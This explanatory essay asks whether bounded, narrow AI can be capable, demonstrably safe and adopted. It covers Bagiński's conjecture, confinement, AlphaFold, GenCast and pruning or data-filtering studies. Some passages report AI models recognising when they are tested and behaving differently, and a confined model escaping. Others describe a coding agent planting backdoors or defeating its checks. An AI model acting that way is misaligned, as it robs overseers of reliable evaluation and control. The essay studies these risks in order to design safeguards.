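# Can bounded AI be capable, demonstrably safe and widely adopted?

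## What bounded AI is and what it would have to prove

Bounded AI is artificial intelligence whose effects stay inside a chosen domain and are limited within it, so that people can infer before deploying it that it will not cause unacceptable damage. The domain is the tasks and surroundings in which the system's makers intend it to work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a taxi around one city. Unbounded AI is any system for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. Both definitions depend on what people can justify, so a harmless system can still count as unbounded if nobody has the evidence to rule out catastrophe.

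Mateusz Bagiński introduced both terms in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025) while working at Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI strategy. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that the world will neither slow AI down nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily strong AI good for humanity. If so, the remaining option is to avoid building systems that would need such a solution. He follows Adam Shimi, another writer on AI safety, in seeing the danger as effects of unknown size that nobody can stop partway. Boundedness addresses the size of the effects. To make them stoppable, Bagiński wants systems to be interruptible, which means that people can halt them after a harmful effect becomes noticeable and before it becomes unacceptable.

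### The conjecture

Bagiński treats each AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for every capability, such as chemistry, persuasion or breaking into computers. He draws two thresholds through this space. A system past the first delivers a significant share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, by which he means AI that surpasses people in quality of thought, speed, numbers or command of information. A system past the second has a combination of capabilities that is enough for catastrophe. He calls the region between them the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" and conjectures that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay within it.

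A system's risk depends on its combination of capabilities. A system that is brilliant at chemistry may be tolerable if it is hopeless at persuasion and hacking, but intolerable if it is good at all three. So systems in the zone would be strong on some dimensions and weak on others, and each would be useful in only a few domains. It would presumably take many such systems to provide the benefits of superintelligence.

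Bagiński lists as open questions whether the zone exists, how big it is and how stable it is. A system could start well inside it and drift out because it keeps learning, or because its owners modify it or move it somewhere new. He finds mixed hints in human psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence that would make it hard to build a system strong in some abilities and weak in others. But dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one ability and leave the rest intact. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone currently knows how to get very good reasoning in a narrow domain without also getting good general reasoning. Whether this can be done is the central technical question, and only experiments can settle it.

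### Four questions about a robot surgeon

Bagiński wants interruptibility as a second layer behind the bound because nobody can measure capabilities perfectly. A system's specification therefore covers how large its effects can get and whether people can stop them, both inside and outside the domain. None of these four answers has to be a number. The system counts as Bounded AI if the specification is enough to infer that deployment will not cause unacceptable damage.

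The answers depend on each other. The larger the possible effects, or the less certain their size, the stronger the assurance must be that people can interrupt the system. Limits on effects should also be tighter outside the domain than inside it, because people have less control there. Ideally, no channel connects the domain to the outside.

One of Bagiński's examples is an AI that guides a surgical robot. It takes in the goal of the operation and the condition of the patient, and produces a plan that it can revise as it goes. He lists safety measures and forbidden capabilities for it but does not sort them into his grid. Sorted, they come out roughly like this:

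| | How large can the effects get? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operation | The planner obeys constraints, such as damaging no organ without the operator's approval. Each plan first runs on a digital model of the patient, and the AI lacks the skill to tamper with that model. | The system displays each simulated movement and its possible results before acting. It defers to the human surgeon where uncertainty is high and the downside huge. |
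| Outside the operation | The AI knows little beyond surgery, biology, medicine and the language it needs to talk with doctors. | Nothing listed. |

The empty cell may not matter much. A robot arm with no network connection has no obvious route to the outside world, and then there is nothing out there to interrupt. (Connect it to the hospital's computers and the cell needs an answer.)

The cell above it is more troubling. Bagiński thinks that in most situations people could still reliably interrupt a system that had somewhat exceeded its safe limits, which would leave a margin for error. But this assumes that harm becomes noticeable before it becomes unacceptable, and a blade can cut an artery before anyone notices a problem. For the surgeon, nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the constraints and the preview, before the movement, and an emergency stop adds little.

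### High-risk domains

Bagiński calls a domain high-risk when the capabilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that can cause unacceptable damage. His examples include surgery, driverless cars, software for life-critical systems, medical research, psychotherapy, and the use of AI on problems that people cannot solve without it. These are much of what people would want advanced AI for.

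He attributes the failures in such domains mostly to incentives. A system that can do little damage does not matter for catastrophic risk, and well-meaning people won't use a system they know can do only damage. The danger comes from systems that can do both great good and great damage. Their promise encourages unwarranted optimism, and companies guard against the risks that fall within their planning horizon. The possible damage is also heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events make up much of it, so precautions against ordinary accidents may do nothing about the worst ones.

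He excludes some domains outright. To bound a system's effects, its builders must know the domain well enough to tell which effects are dangerous and to notice them in time. If the possible damage is large and they understand the domain poorly, they cannot fill in the grid. His example is automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Subtasks may still qualify if people can reliably oversee the work or verify the result. A program that searches for a proof, which a separate checker then confirms, would seem to qualify, but a system that sets the whole research agenda would not.

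### Limits in the model and limits around it

A bound can apply to an AI model or to the system that contains it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, distinguishes a model, which is a program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. A capability limit restricts what the model itself knows or can do. Confinement restricts what the system can reach or change, through permissions, isolation, or a requirement that a human or program approve its actions.

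The system's capabilities determine the effects, and Bagiński points out that the parts around a model can expand or reduce those capabilities. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, expands them. The same product may well include a monitor, which reduces them by reading the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

He also describes a proposal, which he does not regard as necessarily serious, that combines both sorts of limit. Developers train a scientist model on a scientific corpus translated entirely into Sumerian, and keep it in isolation. They train a second, weaker model to translate Sumerian into English, but only when the passage concerns medical research. People interact with the scientist model only through the translator. The isolation and the translator confine the scientist model, and the Sumerian limits its capability. If it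 got out, it would struggle to manipulate anyone online, and it would leave traces of a language that almost nobody else writes there.

Bagiński argues that bounded AI needs both capability limits and confinement, because confinement works only on a model too weak, along the relevant dimensions, to get round it. The surgeon easily meets this condition, since skill with a scalpel doesn't help in breaking a simulator. The condition is much harder to meet for another of his examples, an agent that writes software. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, with no person carrying out each one.) He requires this agent to be good at software engineering but unable to plant backdoors deliberately. That limit looks unavailable, because a backdoor is software, and an agent that can write sound access controls can also write unsound ones. Safety then has to depend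 on confinement, in the form of extensive tests, formal guarantees and a ban on the agent improving itself. But the skill the agent must have is also the one most useful for defeating those measures.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A space with a dimension for every capability is hard to reason about. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead uses three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the serious danger lies in systems that are high in all three. He uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that lack this combination and stay under human control, but warns that a tool, such as a chainsaw, is not automatically safe.

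Bengio and colleagues adopt the same scheme. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but not highly intelligent or general. A future car that drives better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent, but they judge its risk of escaping human control negligible because it would lack generality. That judgment does not cover other unacceptable damage, such as running someone over. They name a way to limit each property. Sandboxing limits autonomy by restricting what an agent can access. Machine unlearning limits generality by suppressing a model's abilities in a hazardous subject. Developers can limit intelligence by using a model no more intelligent than the task requires. Bengio and colleagues concede that such methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

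The three properties also affect one another. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of them tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. In another footnote, he observes that driving, nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the real world when it must meet safety-critical standards of reliability. This is a problem for bounded AI generally, because a system can need considerable generality to work in a domain that looks narrow in a product description.

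Earlier proposals can be classified by the property they limit. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting autonomy. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user. Agents and tools both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but an agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, who decides. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of very advanced AI. He also suggested that a powerful enough tool could help to solve the problem of making agents safe, which is close to the job that Bagiński excludes.

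Karnofsky had also supposed that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unworried about advanced AI. He dropped that idea in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) because he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. That leaves the case for tools largely unchanged. The objections that Bagiński collects are more serious. Agents are far more useful than tools in many domains, so people have reason to break the rule. The category is also fuzzy, so people can technically follow the rule while ignoring its purpose. And a sufficiently intelligent system with a goal would have an incentive to become more like an agent.

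In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler put the limit on the scope of each system. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which, in Bagiński's summary, delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. The collection as a whole would be general. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" takes the place in his scheme of "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and that agents are useful products within the scheme but not central to it. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That difference matters a great deal here because a language model is itself general, trained on broad data and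 usable for many unrelated tasks. A service built on one can therefore be limited to a narrow task even though the underlying model is general.

Bagiński's own proposal lets systems act as agents, but only within a restricted domain. He claims that this largely eases the problems of Tool AI without removing them. That seems fair for the first problem, since customers who already have agents have less reason to cheat. The fuzziness remains, but it is now about where the domain ends.

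### What early 2025 suggested, and what has changed

Bagiński had several reasons to think the technical problem tractable. One was that general knowledge evidently did not bring mastery of every domain. Two years after GPT-4's release, language models had made little difference to the economy, and fitting a knowledgeable model into a real application took a lot of human work. He warned that this might change soon if models learned to integrate themselves into applications.

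By July 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, revenues from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year, and developers were releasing agents faster and giving them more autonomy. But they also find consistent gaps between how agents score on benchmarks and what they do reliably in the real world, and they say that doubts about reliability are holding back adoption. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk that treats AI as a "normal technology", argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be right, but the work of integrating AI was never much of a safety bound. It held back the benefits along with the harms, and it does not stop a determined user.

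Uneven ability was the second reason. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions and could not play noughts and crosses optimally, even with instruction in the prompt. It and its relatives were also worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks, which suggested a trade-off between competences. OpenAI's Deep Research, Bagiński reports, could not add four-digit numbers. (His footnote tells a stranger story: after four minutes it came back with correct answers to five unrelated three-digit sums.)

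Examples like these quickly become outdated, and some of the gains since then have been on the dimensions that the conjecture requires to stay low. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has significantly increased cyber capabilities, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. They also find that frontier systems have become more autonomous, more general and more intelligent. Spikiness may persist; *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists it among the reasons why superintelligence might take longer to arrive. But accidental weaknesses are a poor basis for a bound, because nobody can promise that the next model will share them. The conjecture depends on weaknesses that developers create deliberately. Bagiński suggests leaving politics and society out of the initial training of a model for drug research,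 which does not need to know about them and would be worse at manipulation without them.

AlphaFold was his proof of concept, and it has held up best, because progress in general models does not make a protein predictor more dangerous on its own. But it is limited as proof because it takes no actions, while the work of the surgeon and the software agent is almost entirely taking actions.

### Four tests

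Anyone who puts a system forward as Bounded AI has to answer four questions, and they are the same for a protein predictor, a driverless taxi or a coding agent:

1. Is it capable enough?
2. Does the bound hold?
3. Can people show both?
4. Will people adopt it?

A bounded AI's capability has to be measured against whatever people would use instead. The comparison should measure how much usefulness, speed or revenue is lost because the system is bounded. The bound must also hold in actual use, which may include hostile users, a domain that changes over time, and a model with some ability to get round its restrictions.

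The third test is separate because a system could pass the first two without anyone being able to know it. Benchmarks can mislead about capability, and safety tests can mislead because some frontier models recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. In a case cited by Bengio and colleagues, Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that evaluators at Apollo Research concluded their results could not offer reliable evidence of its alignment. Evaluators of a narrow system with no concept of a test would avoid this problem, but they would still have to make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

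Whether bounded AI reduces the overall danger depends on adoption. Bagiński hopes that a working alternative, at a minimal sacrifice of short-term profit, could get the industry to stop thinking in terms of a race to general AI. For that to happen, people must choose bounded systems where they would otherwise have used unbounded ones, and others may still build unbounded ones.

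## Protein structure and weather prediction

AlphaFold, which Bagiński cites as a proof of concept, is a narrow system: it is competent in one domain and of little use outside it. Learned weather models are also narrow. They forecast from patterns in past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, as older models do. Both have reached the top of their fields, so a system can excel without general ability. How much this shows about bounded AI depends on why they succeeded.

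### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in a cell. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the second version, AlphaFold2.

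The input is the protein's sequence of amino acids, lined up with the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences contain clues to the structure, because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. One part of the network works out how the amino acids relate to each other in space, and a second part moves them into position. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* explains that the program then feeds its output back in for three more rounds of refinement. According to *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*, the result is a set of coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. *Deep learning in bioinformatics* notes that each structure comes with a confidence score, which is the program's only other output.

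A contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested such programs every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure provide the protein's sequence, research groups submit their predictions, and assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure once it is available. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge. No program can have memorised a structure that nobody has published, so the results are unusually clean evidence of capability.

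AlphaFold2 won the 2020 contest with a summed score of 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), written by the contest's organisers, also gives scores out of 100 for how closely a predicted backbone matches the real one. In 2020, the best predictions for single proteins had a median score above 90. Scores had barely improved by 2024, probably because the laboratory measurements are too uncertain to reveal further gains. For three targets that year, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

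Biologists use the predictions widely. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026) lists work towards a malaria vaccine and more resilient crops among the uses. Version 6 of the public database held 241,070,489 predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, and by September 2026 EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million. The database also includes complexes, which are proteins bound to each other. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* describes adding pairs of identical proteins as a first step towards a full account of how human proteins interact.

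### What structure predictors still get wrong

Single proteins are hard to predict mainly when they are large. In 2024, the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that only three of these came from proteins of fewer than 500 amino acids. Antibodies attached to their targets are even harder to predict, probably because the two molecules did not evolve together, so the usual evolutionary clues are missing. Scores were poor for three of the eight such complexes. Most methods also fail on proteins that switch between several shapes. Predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins are often less accurate than experiments, although AlphaFold3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold, beat every competing group at this task.

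Structure prediction has failed most clearly for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. When there was no known structure of a related molecule to copy from, almost all predictions were poor, and the learned methods did no better than traditional ones.

The organisers have since made the contest harder. In its call for 2026 targets, CASP suggested that any structure AlphaFold3 can already model well is probably too easy. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. The report relied on the winners' account, and a first place does not establish how accurate the predictions were. The team's system runs several specialised predictors in parallel and selects the best candidate, so narrow systems were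 still winning in November 2026.

### How a learned model forecasts the weather

GenCast, another Google DeepMind system, represents the atmosphere as a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart and values for over 80 variables, such as temperature and wind. Given the two most recent states, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until a plausible state for 12 hours later remains. It then treats that state as the latest one and repeats the process, completing a 15-day forecast in 30 steps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how repeated runs with fresh noise produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is.

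The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For one quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature in Rome, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

where *y* is what happened and *X* and *X′* are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble. Lower is better. The first term is the average miss, and the second gives credit for spread. An ensemble whose members all agree gets no such credit, so it pays in full for being confidently wrong.

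The leading operational medium-range forecast was ENS, a physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported that their model, GenCast, had greater skill than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. However, they used different reference data for each system, scoring GenCast against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which it had also trained, and ENS against ECMWF's operational data.

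ECMWF also built its own learned model, AIFS. Its first version makes a single forecast, which *AIFS* (2024) compares with the single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, IFS. The paper scores both against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the true state of the atmosphere. AIFS was worse on the first day and better at longer ranges. The analysis may favour IFS at short range, because ECMWF uses short IFS forecasts in producing it.

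*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) tested the ensemble version more fairly. It compared 50 learned forecasts with 50 from the physics-based ensemble over 15 days, starting both systems from the same conditions and scoring them against the same analysis. The measures were CRPS, the error of the ensemble's average, its correlation with the observed departures from normal weather, and the spread. The learned ensemble, on its finer grid, had higher skill for most surface variables. But even with an objective score, people must choose what to score against, and that choice mattered here too. For wind and temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the finer grid looked worse than a coarser one when scored against the analysis, but much better when scored against observations.

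The learned ensemble now runs at ECMWF as AIFS-ENS. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) calls it ECMWF's ensemble forecasting system and compares it with IFS forecasts for the second half of 2025. AIFS-ENS still starts each forecast from the initial conditions of the older, physics-based system, and would need another source for them without that system.

Learned models' forecasts of extreme weather warrant caution. Price and colleagues claim that GenCast predicts extreme weather and tropical cyclones better than ENS, but they developed it. A high average score is also weak evidence about the rare, extreme events that matter most, because ordinary days dominate the average. And when a storm is more violent than any in its training record, a learned model has to extrapolate, while a physical model can at least apply the same equations.

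### Why these problems suited narrow systems

Both fields had abundant data from a single domain. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, and meteorologists had decades of reconstructed global weather. RNA comes close to a natural experiment on this condition. The contest and many of the methods are the same as for proteins, but the archive holds far fewer RNA structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is the likelier main reason for the failure. (They allow that RNA may also be inherently harder.)

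Success was also easy to define. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind chose a problem where it could show clearly, even to itself, whether it had succeeded. Researchers can train directly towards a clear score, and outsiders can check the result.

Limiting the effects of these systems took almost no extra work, because a list of atomic coordinates or a map of next week's rain does nothing until a person uses it. Nobody had to restrict AlphaFold's permissions or teach it to defer to people. A malicious person could still misuse a predicted structure, and limiting what the program itself can do would not prevent that.

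Finally, errors show only when somebody measures reality, which limits how many can be found. In May 2026, the Biohub institute released an atlas of 1.1 billion protein structures predicted by its program ESMFold2. Most belong to poorly characterised proteins found in samples from soil, oceans and other environments, and laboratories will presumably never measure more than a small fraction of them. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that the computational biologist Martin Steinegger questions how well the program handles proteins unlike the known ones, where his team had found its predecessor weak. Users of such an atlas depend on the confidence scores. CASP has found the scores that model builders supply consistently reliable for proteins, but it could only check them on proteins that somebody had measured.

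Forecasters can always check a weather forecast against the actual weather, but possibly too late. They discover that they missed a cyclone when it lands, so being able to interrupt the model doesn't help much. The main safeguards are the thousands of earlier forecasts that people have already checked and forecasters' ability to consult a second, physics-based ensemble before deciding whether to issue a warning.

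### How far the inference goes

These cases show that narrow systems can be excellent and that people will adopt them. They are much weaker evidence that narrow systems can succeed at tasks that need language, planning or action, because those tasks lack most of the conditions above.

The main difference is that a forecast does not change the weather, so developers can score a forecasting model on old data as fairly as if it had been running at the time. An agent changes its situation with every step. If Bagiński's robot surgeon makes a different first cut from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A system can learn what surgeons did from records of past operations, but those records can't fully test a system that does something else. A robot surgeon's output is also a physical movement of a blade, and its score is harder to define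 because a good operation balances speed against blood loss and future mobility.

A defender of bounded AI could reply that people can often leave the prediction to a narrow system and take the action themselves, as with the tools Karnofsky proposed. This reply is good where prediction was the bottleneck, as in structural biology, but much weaker where customers are paying to have the action done for them.

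AlphaFold was also easier to adopt than bounded AI will usually be. It competed with slow laboratory work and weaker specialized programs. No general model could do the job, so biologists gave up nothing by choosing a bounded system. AlphaFold's popularity therefore doesn't show whether they would have chosen it over an unbounded system that could do the same work.

### General models in the same domain

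General-purpose rivals to specialised models are now appearing. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models match or beat specialised ones on most of its computational protein tasks, using only reasoning and code. The general models were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures, which is AlphaFold's task. OpenAI also tested designs in the laboratory against five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which relays a report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and select the candidates for those tests, and OpenAI's head of life sciences research said that key stages still need them. Some scientists suspect that the general models succeed partly by recalling training data.

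*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict protein structures on their own. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, the agents were reasonably accurate when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurate when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. This last weakness matters for safety because reliable estimates of their own accuracy are among the most useful things specialised predictors provide.

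So general models have not matched AlphaFold at its own task, but they are attractive because they are more flexible. OpenAI points out that each specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input, and that coordinating several takes expertise. Its researchers could tell GPT-6.2 which two atoms form a bond and ask how the rest of the molecule would fit, without retraining the model. Confining a model to one task sacrifices this flexibility, a drawback nobody could see until there was a general model to compare.

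DeepMind itself is moving in this direction. It has dissolved the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the lab is now also building systems on Gemini, its general model, to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Moult was not surprised by the break-up, since the team had done what it set out to do. Other groups still build specialised predictors, and the public database remains available.

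General agents can also incorporate narrow resources as tools. In October 2026, the American arm of the Protein Data Bank opened a server through which AI agents can query its archive. It did so because a language model relying on memory can fabricate details of a structure, according to RCSB PDB's *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026). Some agents already help with laboratory work too. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to reconstruct the structure of a bacterial virus's protein particle from microscope images in 34 hours, a job that could otherwise take weeks, according to Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин*. Claude also made two errors, which people caught. It recommended an additive that delayed the project by two weeks, and it omitted a standard processing step, which led to an inaccurate map.

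AlphaFold was so easy to bound because a person decided whether to act on its predictions. If an agent requests a predicted structure and then orders an experiment based on it, the predictor is as narrow as before, but no person makes that decision, so the safety case would have to cover the agent.

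## Experiments in making general models narrow

AlphaFold is narrow because its makers trained it only on proteins. A language model starts out general, so to turn it into a bounded system, developers must keep it strong in the domain where people want it and weaken it elsewhere, or at least wherever strength would be dangerous.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) starts from the observation that the best AI systems in most fields are general, which is awkward for anyone hoping to build narrow ones. The leading models in mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history, and most specialised models are general models with some extra training. This may be only a matter of convenience, or it may follow from how neural networks learn.

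### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial puzzle in which a network receives a string of ones and zeros. It must answer 1 if certain positions hold an odd number of ones, and 0 if they hold an even number. Each skill in the puzzle depends on its own fixed set of positions, and a few extra digits, called control bits, indicate which skills to use. The network is not given the positions for each skill, so it has to learn them from examples.

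Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1. Skill A reads positions 2, 5 and 9, and skill B reads positions 1, 4 and 6.

| Skills switched on | Digits to read | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

A network can solve the combined problem by discovering all six positions from scratch. But if it has already learned A and B, it only needs to combine their answers. Here those are 0 and 1, which contain an odd number of ones, so the combined answer is 1.

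The main experiment used 64 digits and four simple skills that read four positions each, so the composite skill had to read sixteen. When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, and those 27 usually needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone learned it.

The puzzle is so hard because partial solutions don't improve a network's accuracy. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen positions still does no better than a coin toss. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks solve the simple skills in one layer and combine the answers in the next. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite skill much faster than networks with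 one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40, compared with 19 of 40).

So a developer who wants a narrow system can't always get it by training only on the narrow task. It is unclear how often this happens outside the puzzle. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that driverless cars work without being trained on internet text. The extra data that helped also consisted entirely of components of the target skill, so the result may be a reason to teach a coding model logic, but it gives little reason to teach it an unrelated subject such as Roman history.

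### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

If broad training is sometimes unavoidable, developers could train a general network first, then remove what they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two unrelated families of puzzle skills. Using a method called pruning, they measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on the skill they wanted to keep, then deleted neurons in order, starting with those that changed it least.

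The skills were tangled together. Pruning quickly degraded the wanted skill, although a little further training could repair it. Even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted skill could survive, a little training often restored part of the unwanted skill too. How tangled the skills were varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

What helped was to tidy the network before cutting it. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the wanted skill while minimising

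$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where *L* is the error on the wanted skill, each group *g* contains the weights *θ* of one neuron, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise them. The penalty falls on each neuron as a whole, so training tends to shrink entire neurons to nothing unless they earn their keep. After this treatment the networks tolerated much more pruning, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of it.

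They then compared pruning with two other ways to make a small specialised model. One was to train it from scratch on the narrow task. The other was distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. In a test on recognising even handwritten digits, pruning reached the required accuracy with less data and with smaller networks. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to specialise it in Python code. It needed much less data than its rivals to reach a given accuracy at a given size. (The comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model in the first place.)

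These results are encouraging for efficiency but reveal little about safety. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their narrow domains, so nobody knows what else the pruned Llama could still do. The cuts do not seem to have been very selective, because after some retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate Python region, or at least none that their method could find.

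Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence comes from a large collection of separate skills or from a single unified algorithm, which is the question that matters most for Bagiński's conjecture. In the first case, developers should in principle be able to extract the skills they want. In the second, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

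### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished language model, known as machine unlearning, have mostly failed against people determined to recover it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes unsafe patterns as hard to remove once a model has learned them. The alternative is to keep the unwanted knowledge out of the training data. Bagiński, for example, suggested training a drug-research model without data about politics.

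In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several language models of identical design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The strictest filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the last phase of training, a milder version passed such documents to a small classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

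The tests used harmless questions on related topics as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They beat chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions but did worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or text comprehension.

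Filtering had a weaker effect in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that the study reports. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these weapons, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove.

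Filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, can work much better than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed offending phrases from the training data but kept the rest of a mostly harmless document. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology and did not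 fall in less related subjects.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also be trained to refuse questions about it. After training to decline medical questions, the model whose training data had tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

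Filtering training data seems to remove knowledge but not inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They speculate that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude, or try to help with a harmful request, without precise knowledge. A model can probably also manipulate people, at least to some extent, without such knowledge. If so, leaving politics out of a drug-research model's training data would make it ignorant of politics, but it might remain fairly persuasive.

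### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers have already used this kind of limit in a major scientific model, Evo 2. They trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life but deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

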